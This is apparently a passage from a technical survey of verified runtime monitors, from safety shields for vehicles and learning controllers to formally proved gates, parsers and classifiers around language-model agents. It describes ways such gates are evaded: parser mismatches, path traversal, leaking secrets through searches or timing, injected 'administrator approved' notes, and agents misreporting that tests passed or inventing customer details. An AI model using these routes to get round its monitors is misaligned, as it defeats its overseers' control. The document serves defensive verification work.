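To test whether the monitor was practical, it was run on a GoPiGo3, a robot built around a Raspberry Pi, starting 75 cm from an obstacle. A deliberately faulty controller jumped to full speed as the robot came close. The monitor overrode it at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from the obstacle. With a correct controller, the robot followed an obstacle that moved away and stopped near its final position, so the monitor did not restrict the robot too much for it to be useful. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists later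 work that extends the approach to robots following a series of waypoints and to a wider range of models.

### Controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. The learner may try dangerous actions during training, and a proof about the finished controller would not prevent the resulting crashes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes a shield, a monitor that runs during and after training. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the learner's chosen action and replace it only if it is unsafe.

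Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use ModelPlex for this purpose. At each step the learner chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor. They prove that the safety theorem about the model then carries over to the learner, during and after training, as long as the world behaves as the model predicts. The proof makes almost no assumptions about the learning algorithm, so it would apply to a large neural network as well as to a simple table of values.

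If the model monitor detects a mismatch, the algorithm allows any action, since a wrong model doesn't justify restrictions. It then rewards the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes. This reduced the number of unsafe states in preliminary experiments with a simulated car, but it doesn't guarantee safety. For a real car in traffic, braking seems a better default than experimenting.

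### Why this works for vehicles

The method depends on two facts about driving. The harm can be defined by quantities that sensors measure, since a collision means that the gap has reached zero, and the equations of motion relate that gap to every command the controller can give. Many harms that an AI agent could cause cannot be defined this way.

A safe fallback must also exist. The byte-counting gate can refuse a request, but a car that receives no new command keeps moving at 20 m/s. Its monitor needs an action that is safe from every state the monitor allows, so the braking rule reserves enough distance to stop.

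For the same reason, a monitor crash matters more in a vehicle. If VeriPhy's program ran out of memory and exited, the robot could keep rolling at the last speed its motors received. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the 777 needs a second controller that can fly it.

### Sensor errors

The braking rule assumes exact measurements of the car's speed and the gap. If engineers can bound the measurement error, they can include that bound in the model. Suppose the speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s and the distance reading by one metre. The monitor must then treat a reading of 20 m/s as 20.5 m/s, and the required gap grows from 54.35 to about 57.7 metres. Mitsch and Platzer treat clock drift and imprecise valves the same way in their water tank example. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

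This reply works only if the error stays within the assumed limit. The GoPiGo3's distance readings are off by at most 3 cm, which a safety margin can cover, but its sensor detects only about 94 percent of obstacles. A margin doesn't help with an obstacle the sensor misses, and VeriPhy's theorem would still hold if the robot hit one, because the theorem assumes correct readings.

Feng and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for random measurement noise. Their shield estimates unknown quantities from repeated measurements, and each estimate uses up part of a fixed allowance for error. In most of their experiments, the allowance limits the probability of an unsafe state to one in ten million per training episode. The learner can choose which measurements to combine, but only before seeing their values, so that it can't pick the ones that make a risky action look safe.

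### Wrong physics

On a wet road, the car might brake at only 3 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² assumed in its model. If the monitor allows acceleration 54.35 metres from the obstacle, the car reaches 21 m/s with 44.1 metres left but needs 73.5 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h, even though the monitor evaluated its formula correctly.

The model monitor would detect that the car was slowing too gradually, but only after braking had begun. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether the car would stay safe if its motion deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. They concede that no controller can guarantee safety if the deviation is unlimited. Someone has to set the limit by judging how bad the road can get, and no proof can establish that this judgment is right.

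Engineers could assume a braking rate of 3 m/s² from the start, but the monitor would then require 83.75 metres on a dry road too. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead describes a way to update the equations, the control program and the safety proof together. According to Feng and colleagues, the paper's agent starts with a finite set of plausible models and discards those its observations contradict. Their own shield can handle quantities that vary continuously, such as the slope of a railway track, but engineers still have to specify in advance what is unknown and within what limits.

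### Too much caution

A monitor that kept the car parked would satisfy the safety theorem. Even a sensible monitor intervenes more often than necessary, because it must allow for the worst possible behavior from a controller whose workings are unknown. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey of such methods, describes some of this caution as unavoidable. The caution can also create new dangers, since hard braking may cause a collision with a car behind, and the braking model does not include that car.

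Feng and colleagues measured the cost of caution in five simulated settings. They compared learners with no shield, with a fixed shield that always assumed the worst, and with one that adapted to its measurements. The shielded learners never crashed. The other columns show the average reward after training:

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
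|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The adaptive shield recovered more than half of the lost reward in every setting. In the aircraft task, it did this by inferring whether the other pilot was also trying to avoid a collision, in which case a gentler manoeuvre was enough. The robot with the fixed shield never learned to cross the river because it could not use what its lamp revealed about the bridge's position.

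These gains require expert work on each new model. The tasks required proofs of 32 statements. KeYmaera X could prove 27 with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. Shielding increased the computing time for training by at most 15 percent.

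## Gates around language-model agents

VeriPhy's theorem holds whatever speeds the robot's untrusted controller chooses. A similar theorem can hold for a gate around a language model, whatever tool requests the model makes. Its proof needs no equations of motion, because the gate can refuse a request. But the model emits text, and ordinary code has to turn that text into a request before the gate can apply any rule.

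### A procedure without a body

When a program calls a procedure, a verifier such as Dafny relies on the procedure's specification and ignores its code. If the procedure has no code and its specification promises nothing about the result, the verifier has to allow for every value of the result's type. Verification tools call this "havoc". Moon and Varshney declare the language model in this way. In shortened form:

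```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM() returns (action: Action)
```

`Action` is a type that lists the requests an agent can make, with their arguments. `extern` marks a method whose code lies outside the proof. Anything Dafny proves about the program that calls this method is true for every value of `Action`. This is the arbitrary-output assumption. The proof needs a list of the forms the model's requests can take, which the gate's developer has to write anyway, but no specification of the model itself.

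For the byte-counting gate, an action is a pair of 32-bit numbers, so the model has 2<sup>64</sup> possible actions at every step. The proof treats both numbers as unknowns in a formula, and it takes the same amount of work however unusual the model's choices are. The model's next request may also depend on every earlier refusal, but a whole session is still one sequence of requests, and the proof covers all sequences.

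Other recent work makes the same assumption. *PerMIT* (2026) presents Lean-checked theorems about an agent's long-term memory that hold for any agent strategy. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as an adversary that may do anything, and considers replacing this adversary with a probability model of the model's outputs. That could show how an agent behaves on average, but the paper regards such results only as a supplement to worst-case analysis.

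Moon and Varshney's declaration contains one restriction. It doesn't list any variables that the method may change, so Dafny assumes that the method doesn't change the caller's variables. The model can return any action, but it cannot reset a running total while choosing one. This assumption is plausible for a model on a remote server, but less so if the code that fetches the model's answer shares a process with the gate and has memory bugs.

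### Three conditions and a theorem

Moon and Varshney describe the software around the model as a transition system with a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions the model can choose, and a set of events. An event is an effect at the boundary between the agent and the world, such as a file read, except that a refused action produces an event with no effect. A transition relation specifies which event and next state can follow a given state and action.

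The comparison is between two systems: an abstract model M, which is simple enough for people to read, and an implementation I, which describes how the software actually works. Each system has a policy, which is a condition on a single step's starting state, action, event and resulting state.

For the byte-counting gate, M's state could be the true total T, a whole number of any size, and I's state could be the 32-bit variable `used`. The events are `send(tool, n)` and `refuse`. The policy permits `send(tool, n)` only if the tool is `read_file` or `search` and T + n is at most 10,000, where T is the total before the step.

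The proof is a simulation, like those for CompCert's passes, with one relation between the states of M and I and another between their events. Here two states are related if T equals `used`, and two events if they are identical. I refines M if three conditions hold:

```
R1   The starting states of M and I are related.

R2   If the current states are related and I takes a step on
     action a with event e, then M can take a step on a with an
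     event related to e, and the new states are related.

R3   If that step of M satisfies M's policy, the matching step
     of I satisfies I's policy.
```

Both totals start at zero, so R1 holds for the gate. R3 holds because related steps have equal totals and identical events. The original gate fails R2. With 9,000 bytes used, it responds to a request for 4,294,960,000 bytes by sending the data and storing 1,704 as the new total. M can only refuse that request, so it has no matching step. The repaired gate also refuses it, and both totals stay at 9,000.

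The events in R2 matter because the policy concerns what leaves the machine. A gate that kept a correct total but sent the data from a refused request would fail R2, since sending is not related to refusing.

By the theorem, if M satisfies its policy at every step for every sequence of actions, and I refines M, then I satisfies its own policy at every step, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof starts from any session of I with any model. By R1, M can start in a related state. By R2, M can match the first step and end in a related state, so it can match each later step the same way. This produces a session of M with exactly the actions the model chose. M satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, including this one, so by R3, the policy also holds at each step of I.

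The argument would fail if M were safe only for sensible sequences of actions, because a strange model could produce a sequence outside that set. The argument also explains why the safety reasoning is about M, where numbers never wrap, while the details of the implementation come up only in R2, one step at a time.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code for building agents. A developer arranges the agent's work as a graph. Each node does one task and emits a label, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. The verified interface has four kinds of action. Under the policy, an agent may read files only in one workspace folder, may call only the tools on a list, and must stop after a fixed number of steps.

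AI models wrote most of the specifications and proofs. The team ran this process four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that answers questions from retrieved documents. In some runs, the model that wrote the safety property had no access to the implementation, which kept it from merely restating what the code does. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and runs in which the model had access to the implementation used 25 to 56 percent more than those in which it did not. Dafny checked each path through an agent's graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. It accepted every final proof, although one generated rule constrained a list that was always empty.

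These figures suggest that cost is not an obstacle for a small framework. Moon and Varshney think the real test will be larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds of action. They also point out that the guarantee gets weaker as the interface allows more. If one permitted action can run any shell command, the theorem is still true but rules out almost nothing.

### Replacing the unproved links

The Dafny source code is verified, but the compiler that translates it to Python, the Python interpreter and the operating system are not. The theorem covers every action sequence, whereas Moon and Varshney tested the Python version on only a few. These sequences mixed permitted and forbidden actions, and the program recorded only permitted events.

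Several existing links could extend the chain downwards:

| Unproved link | Possible replacement |
|---|---|
| Dafny's verifier and compiler | the verified versions that translate to CakeML |
| Python interpreter | machine code from CakeML or CompCert, or a proof about a binary |
| Parser for the model's text | a verified parser |
| Operating system | a verified kernel, such as seL4 |

None of them would fit without extra work. The verified Dafny compiler does not support the custom data types and sequences that the PocketFlow proof uses, so programmers would first have to encode the four kinds of action as numbers.

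Moving to machine code would also remove a weakness in the arbitrary-output assumption. The theorem covers every value of type `Action`, but Python does not stop the connecting code from returning a value of another type. The byte-counting gate receives two 32-bit numbers, and every 64-bit pattern is a valid pair, so the model's side cannot supply a value that the theorem does not cover.

### Complete mediation

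The theorem is about events in the implementation's transition system. It supports conclusions about the world only if every effect the model can have passes through the gate, a condition called complete mediation. Moon and Varshney assume this condition, which they call effect exclusivity. It fails if a tool opens its own network connection, or if the agent writes a program and runs it without the gate.

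If the model runs on another company's server, each call to it sends that company the conversation, including any files the agent has read. The byte-counting gate doesn't count this traffic. The designer has to decide whether the provider is inside the boundary and state the theorem accordingly.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating the model as an untrusted actor and places the checks outside the agent, in Amazon's commercial gateway for agents. The gateway checks only the tool traffic that goes through it, so an agent with another route to a tool can bypass the checks. The gateway also hides tools that its rules would always deny. It must still refuse calls to them, because a model assumed capable of any output might guess a hidden tool's name.

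Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, base complete mediation on credentials. Only the component that carries out approved actions holds the passwords and keys needed to change anything, so the database or service rejects requests from anywhere else. Their system checks signed records of what the gate's program did, rather than proving the program correct. The theorem about those records includes a separate term for the probability that some effect went unrecorded.

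Credentials protect services that require them, but they can't enforce the byte limit, because an attacker-controlled server will accept data from anyone. To enforce the limit, a sandbox has to block every network connection except the tool runner's.

### Cedar and its Lean model

The gateway's rules are written in Cedar, an authorization language that Amazon developed for ordinary applications. A Cedar policy contains "permit" and "forbid" rules, and the gateway allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. The gateway's policy checks became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

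*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes proofs about a model of Cedar written in Lean. The proofs show, for example, that a request is always denied if a forbid rule matches it, and that the order of the rules never affects the decision. The production program is a separate one of about 15,700 lines of Rust, compared with 1,673 for the Lean model, and no proof connects the two. Instead, the developers generate millions of random policies and requests each day and check that both programs give the same answers.

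Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing found another 21. Six of the 21 came from a test of Cedar's policy parser, which has no Lean model.

Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving Cedar's Rust code correct, but judged in 2024 that the verification tools were not ready. That may be less true now, since Claude has used Verus to verify a Python interpreter written in Rust. Still, a company that uses Cedar today relies on testing to check that the program making the decisions matches the proved model.

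Cedar's proofs also cover a tool for the people who write policies. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents this tool, which translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, with a Lean proof that the translation is correct. The solver can compare two versions of a policy over all possible requests. In one of AWS's examples, a condition is added to an exception in a discount rule. The change looks stricter, but it lets an agent apply a discount that the old rule would have blocked, on an order of 73 limited-edition items.

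Plain Cedar cannot express the byte limit, because each decision depends only on the current request. An application could include the running total in the request, but then unproved code would do the counting. Dogwood, an extension that AWS released in 2026, has rules that can refer to earlier events and add up values.

Such rules bring back a problem from the table of assumptions about the gate. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example of a $5,000 cap on total transfers. Three requests to transfer $2,000 arrive before any transfer finishes. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. The byte-counting gate adds each request's size to its total when it allows the request, so it avoids this error as long as it handles one request at a time.

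The count can also omit older events or start over. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can cover at most the previous 24 hours, and a new session starts with an empty history. The caller supplies the session's identifier. If a model could choose it, the model could give itself another 10,000 bytes whenever it liked, so ordinary code has to set it. InfoQ also reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on rules that depend on past events. Amazon's product can therefore enforce a limit like the gate's, but without the formal analysis that makes Cedar attractive.

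### A governance kernel in Rocq

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) describes proofs about Mashin, a system for running AI workflows. A Mashin program can act only by issuing directives, such as a web request or a call to a language model. A wrapper adds four checks before each directive and three recording steps after it. If a check fails, the program loops forever and does nothing more. The development has 454 theorems and about 12,000 lines of Rocq.

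The main theorem is that every program inside this wrapper is safe, whatever directives it issues. The definition of "safe" uses a flag that starts at false. A check sets the flag to true, and input or output is safe only while the flag is true.

This definition is weaker than its name suggests. A check sets the flag to true even if it refuses the directive, and nothing sets the flag back to false. A program that requested permission once, was refused and deleted files anyway would count as safe. Mashin's wrapper does not do this, and McCann proves separately, for a model of the interpreter, that a denied directive causes no input or output. That theorem is more useful for understanding what the gate prevents.

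McCann used random tests to connect the proofs with the running system, checking seven properties on 10,000 inputs each. On the 188th input, the specification allowed an agent to run a command but the runtime refused, because the permission's name was missing from a list. After the developers fixed this, the tests found no further disagreements.

Seventy thousand tests can miss a rare error. Suppose the original byte-counting gate has used 5,000 bytes. Only 5,000 of the 4.3 billion possible sizes make its sum wrap round, so 70,000 sizes picked uniformly at random have about an 8 percent chance of including one. Good test generators would do better because they favour extreme values, but a proof attempt finds the error regardless of which sizes are tested.

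McCann's account of the connection is also inconsistent. McCann writes in one place that the decision-making component runs code extracted from Rocq, and in another that the project has not extracted Rocq code to the runtime's language. Descriptions of the tests also differ on whether they exercised the deployed runtime or only a reference interpreter. Until these points are clear, it seems safest to regard the kernel as a verified model with a tested implementation.

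### Other monitors for agents

Moon and Varshney contrast their proof with three earlier systems. VeriGuard verifies model-generated policy code, AgentSpec is a language for writing run-time monitors, and CaMeL is an interpreter that controls how information flows between an agent's steps. According to Moon and Varshney, none of the three includes a proof about the framework that turns the model's choices into effects.

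In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of such methods. They judged run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Refinement proofs don't have that restriction, because induction extends a rule such as the byte limit to sessions of any length.

### Reading the model's text

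Moon and Varshney's proof starts once a value of type `Action` exists, so it does not cover the parser that comes before. This gap is awkward because the parser is the part of the wrapper most directly exposed to the model.

Even a parser without memory bugs can read a request differently from the tool runner. Many agents write requests in JSON, a text format of names and values:

```
{"tool": "search", "tool": "delete_file"}
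```

When a JSON object contains the same name twice, some libraries keep the first value and others keep the last. If the gate's library keeps "search" and the tool runner parses the same text again with a library that keeps "delete_file", the gate approves a search and the agent deletes a file.

Commercial firewalls have had bugs of this kind. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) cites a 2025 flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product, where two layers of software simplified a web address differently, so attackers could get past the login. The PocketFlow policy could have a similar flaw, because it requires only that each file's path start with the workspace's path. The path `/work/../home/key` starts with `/work`, but an operating system would normally open a file outside that folder. Unless other code resolves the dots first, the theorem does not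 rule out this read.

A verified parser comes with a proof that covers every possible input. EverParse, for example, generates C parsers from a description of a format and guarantees that they accept an input if and only if it fits the description. It also guarantees that they never read outside the input, never overflow in their arithmetic and always finish.

Iammongkol and colleagues used EverParse to build a whole gate for web requests. They pack the request, the user's permissions and up to eight rules into 75 bytes, and describe a format that these bytes fit only if some rule allows the request, so checking the format also decides whether to allow the request. EverParse generates about 4,000 lines of C from the 245-line description. Because the rules are part of the input, one proof covers every set of rules that fits in it, so an administrator can change the rules without a new proof.

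A second verified program, of 1,264 lines, reads the raw web request and compares the address byte by byte with a fixed list, without simplifying it first. The program therefore treats two spellings of an address as different addresses and rejects any spelling that is not on the list. This is inconvenient for administrators, who must list every spelling they want to allow, but it avoids the risk that two components simplify the same address differently.

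The approach cannot handle patterns such as "any file in this folder". The solver proved a gate with eight rules in 19 seconds but ran out of memory on one with 32, with about 24 gigabytes available. Users still have to trust EverParse, the solver, the C compiler and a short piece of code that copies bytes into place. The gate also takes the number of requests so far as a one-byte input. If the component that counts requests let that byte wrap from 255 to 0, the gate would still work correctly, but it would apply its limit to the wrong number.

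Verified parsers also exist for several standard formats. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) covers CBOR, a binary format for structured data. *VUPER* (2026) presents a parser and serializer for a form of ASN.1, another binary format, verified together in Rocq. The serializer turns values back into bytes. Language models write text, so neither parser could read a model's output directly.

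### The byte-counting gate with its parser

The gate's developer can avoid a general JSON parser by choosing a simpler format. Each request could be a single line of at most 4,096 bytes, consisting of `search` or `read_file`, one space and the argument. The parser rejects everything else, including capital letters in the tool's name and a second space before the argument. With a serializer for the same format, two properties are worth proving:

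```
parse(serialize(r)) = r                  for every request r
if parse(s) = r, then s = serialize(r)   for every byte string s
```

The second property means each request has only one encoding, so the JSON problem cannot occur. After approving a request, the gate should pass on the serialized form of the value it checked and discard the model's original text. If the tool runner uses the same verified parser, then by the first property it recovers exactly the request the gate approved.

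The parser should also count the bytes itself, because a model that declared the size of its own request could declare 10 bytes and send 4,000. The parser's count can never exceed 4,096. With at most 10,000 bytes used, the sum is at most 14,096 and cannot wrap, so even the original gate would be correct behind this parser. The repaired test is still better because it stays correct if someone later connects the gate to a different parser.

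With the parser inside the proof, the arbitrary-output assumption applies to raw text:

```
For every sequence of byte strings that the model emits:

   every request passed to the tool runner is a valid
   read_file or search request, and
   the lengths of all these requests add up to at most 10,000 bytes.
```

This removes one assumption about the gate, that the parser reports the right tool and size. The theorem still does not cover what the tool runner does with a request. An ordinary web search also sends an address and headers, which the parser does not count, so the developer must either include them in the limit or explicitly exclude them.

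## What a rule over actions can and cannot prevent

The gate's theorem holds for any text a model emits, but it covers only tool names and byte counts. A gate can prevent a particular harm only if someone can express that harm as a rule over actions that the gate can enforce.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before a step that would break a policy. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which a run can violate only at a specific point. This is because a monitor must decide from the run so far, without information about future steps or about what the program would have done with different inputs.

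A monitor that can only halt an agent cannot enforce a policy that the agent must eventually report its results to the user. However long the agent has gone without reporting, it could still do so, and halting it would guarantee that it never does. Schneider's example is a service provider that a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the provider deliver. Requiring delivery within 60 seconds would turn the policy into a safety property, but a monitor still couldn't enforce it, because the deadline would pass even if the monitor halted the provider.

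A rule over actions cannot enforce information-flow policies, for a different reason. Suppose an agent's searches must not depend on the contents of a confidential file. Even a harmless-looking search for the weather in Paris leaks information about the file if the agent would have searched for Rome had the contents been different. As with secrecy in compiled code, the violation can only be detected by comparing runs.

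A monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The byte-counting gate could similarly refuse every search after the first read_file request. No search could then depend on a file the agent had read in that session. But an agent investigating a crash couldn't read the log and then search for the error message.

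Monitors can enforce more policies if they can hold actions back. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, consider a policy that any program that takes an action must eventually perform an audit. Their monitor pretends to carry out the program's actions, then releases them all once the audit happens. This works for any policy under which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid state, as a series of database transactions does. Tether's disposable file layer applies the same idea to an agent's commands. Holding actions back still doesn't help with information flow, since the monitor can observe only one run.

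It also fails for actions that need the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email until it has seen the reply. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a gate which must decide on each irreversible tool call before it happens can therefore enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot reverse the payment if no confirmation comes. Designers can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment, which is a safety property.

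### What fits into 10,000 bytes

The byte limit is useful against bulk theft. Copying a four-gigabyte customer database through the gate without compression would take at least 400,000 sessions.

The limit does much less to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key takes 64 characters in hexadecimal, so a single session could send out about 150 keys inside search requests. A lower limit would reduce that number, but the agent could still reveal a one-bit secret, such as which of two companies a client plans to buy, by choosing between two ordinary searches. The agent can also convey information through the timing of its requests, which the gate doesn't count.

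### Harms in an action and harms in its meaning

A gate can detect some harms from the request alone, such as a connection to an unlisted network address or a payment above a limit. It can detect others if it also records where each value came from. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes such a gate for a simulated bank in AgentDojo, a benchmark that places an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. The gate lets the agent pay only accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. None of 288 attacks succeeded with the gate, compared with 46.5 percent without it.

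In eight of the 288 cases, the rule permitted the attacker's payment because the agent sent it to somebody already in the transaction history. The gate also refused a legitimate payment, because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in the bill. An attacker's account number also reaches the agent through a document it reads, so the gate cannot tell whether a bill is genuine from the user's request or the origin of the number.

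*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop's agent serving a customer who was reluctant to give identifying details. The agent invented a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the lookup tool accepted these details. The paper proposes a gate that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. That would stop invented customers, but not a caller who supplies someone else's real details.

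Deception and bad advice may involve no suspicious action. An agent that falsely tells its user that all the tests passed has only produced text. Yu and colleagues encountered this in AgentDojo's travel tasks, where one attack targeted only the agent's answer, so the gate had no tool call to check. If an agent persuades an administrator to switch off the backups, the administrator performs the harmful action, which the gate does not check.

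A rule over actions can prevent some of the harm from code an agent writes, but not all of it. Suppose the gate also allowed the agent to write files in the project folder. The gate could check each file's path and size, but the file might contain a script that deletes the backups when somebody runs it a week later. If the script runs in a sandbox, the sandbox can block the deletion. But a script that calculates the wrong dose of a medicine would run in the same sandbox without breaking any rule.

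### A learned classifier inside the gate

One response is to use a learned classifier for the parts of a rule that depend on meaning. Ray gives the example of a rule against emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Ordinary code can check the list, but recognising personal data takes a model.

A proof can still cover the code around the classifier. It treats the classifier's output as arbitrary, just as it treats the agent's:

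```
For every sequence of requests and of classifier outputs:

   every request passed to the tool runner satisfies the fixed rule, and
   the classifier received that same request and returned "allow".
```

A crash, a timeout or an unreadable answer blocks the request, because none of them counts as "allow". The byte limit also holds if the classifier approves everything, because the classifier can only add refusals to those the fixed rule already makes.

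Some published designs would fail this proof. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) let a request through if their own code raises an error. The researchers chose this to avoid wrongful refusals. The reviewer that Sah and colleagues tested is a language model, and after it rejects three proposals in a row, the last one goes ahead anyway.

The theorem does not make the classifier any more accurate. Suppose it misses 1 percent of harmful requests, the agent makes 100 of them, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is

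```
1 − (1 − 0.01)^100  =  0.63
```

Bringing this below 5 percent requires a miss rate of about 0.05 percent. To show that rate with 95 percent confidence, developers would have to test the classifier on about 5,800 harmful cases without a single miss. False alarms also accumulate. If the classifier wrongly refuses 5 percent of harmless requests, a task with 40 of them has an 87 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

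Assuming independence is also optimistic when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it. When Ray added a short note to harmful instructions, claiming that an administrator had approved them, the miss rates of eight of 11 classifiers rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Ray also tried a statistical method that sets the classifier's threshold from a sample of violations, so that the expected miss rate stays below a target as long as future violations resemble the sample. At a target of 5 percent, all 23 classifiers had to block everything. This is probably due more to the small sample than to the classifiers. Ray had 35 harmful instructions and used half of them at a time, which is fewer than the 19 the method needs to certify 5 percent. At a target of 10 percent, one classifier missed 1 percent of the harmful instructions but refused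 78 percent of the harmless ones.

The classifier's uncertainty remains even when a solver checks its output. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers small yes-or-no questions about what an agent did, and a solver checks whether the answers satisfy the user's requirements. If the model wrongly reports that a meal contains no allergens, the solver's proof that the order is safe will be valid but based on a false description. The method beat asking a model for an overall verdict by 16.6 percent on average, but the reference answers came from a vote among three models, one of which was also the judge in the main comparison.

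### What a certified classifier guarantees

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove a property of the classifier itself. Such a classifier converts a text into a long list of numbers. Its last step multiplies each number by a trained weight, adds the results and a constant, and uses a function σ to map the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

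They verified only this last step. They ran 10,000 known toxic texts through each classifier and drew boxes around the resulting lists of numbers. The lowest score in a box is easy to compute, because each number can take its worst value independently of the others. With two numbers x and y, for example:

```
score = σ(2x − y)          box: 1 ≤ x ≤ 3,  0 ≤ y ≤ 1
worst point: x = 1, y = 1      score = σ(1) = 0.73
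```

With a threshold of 0.5, the last step flags every point in this box. If the box extended down to x = 0.2, the lowest score would be 0.35 and the proof would fail.

It failed for every configuration of boxes on all three classifiers. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored 0.07 or less, so the size of the boxes was not the only reason. Kezins and colleagues then fitted probability distributions to the toxic texts and calculated how much of each distribution the last step would flag. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90 percent for the classifier based on GPT-2, 80 percent for the one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55 percent for the one based on BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100 percent but reduced its accuracy on test texts from 90 to 70.5 percent.

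Even a successful box proof would guarantee only that the last step flags every list of numbers in the box. It would not show that a new toxic text produces a list inside the box, because that depends on the rest of the network. The 90 percent figure is the chance of catching the next toxic text only if the fitted distribution also describes future texts. The proof would guarantee nothing about kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 texts, such as privacy violations.

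### The cost in completed tasks

Permitting fewer actions makes a gate's theorem more informative but can make the agent less useful. People often cite as evidence the "verifier tax" that Sah and colleagues measured on customer-service tasks. Their reviewer intercepted up to 94 percent of rule-breaking proposals, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation. The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (word fragments), partly because of an added planning stage. Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their survey, but they rate the certainty of the evidence "very low" because nobody has replicated the figures.

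The study's baseline suggests that the reviewer did not cause the poor results. The agents completed between 0 and 2.6 percent of tasks safely without the reviewer, and between 0 and 4.7 percent with it. Overall completion fell from 28.7 to 25.3 percent in one setting and rose slightly in the other three. The agents were small models that broke rules in most of the tasks they completed. Since one violation makes a task unsafe, stopping most violations can still leave few safe tasks. The extra computation is a real drawback, but a gate made of ordinary code largely avoids it.

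Other experiments show completion moving in both directions:

| Gate | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Completed tasks, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, airline (Reddy and colleagues) | not measured | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Fixed rules, bank (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Strict classifier (Ray) | 4.7% → 0.4% | 25.4% → 18.0% |
| Lenient classifier (Ray) | 4.7% → 3.2% | 25.4% → 24.3% |

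The airline's booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. When the gate refused such a request, the agent had a chance to do the task properly. Reddy and colleagues found that one of their four gates produced nearly all the gain and that only 5 percent of another gate's refusals were correct. The gates added little in a simulated shop whose tools already checked the rules.

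The bank's loss was measured on only 16 tasks and could be chance, but its main cause is clear. Legitimate tasks sometimes involve an account that the agent learns about by reading, as with the unpaid bill. A gate blocks little useful work unless harmful requests look like useful ones.

Refusals also change what the agent does next. In a paired rerun of 389 tasks, Ray's strict classifier prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the classifier in place. Developers therefore cannot work out a gate's effect from logs of sessions that ran without one.

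### Judging a program before it runs

If a gate permits an agent to run programs, a single approved action can do almost anything. The gate could try to check each program first. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit on such checks. Suppose a checker accepts a program only with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can verify, and never accepts a program that would perform some forbidden operation. Then there is a safe program that it never accepts:

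```
program q:
    for each possible certificate c:
        if the checker accepts c as evidence that q is safe:
            perform the forbidden operation
```

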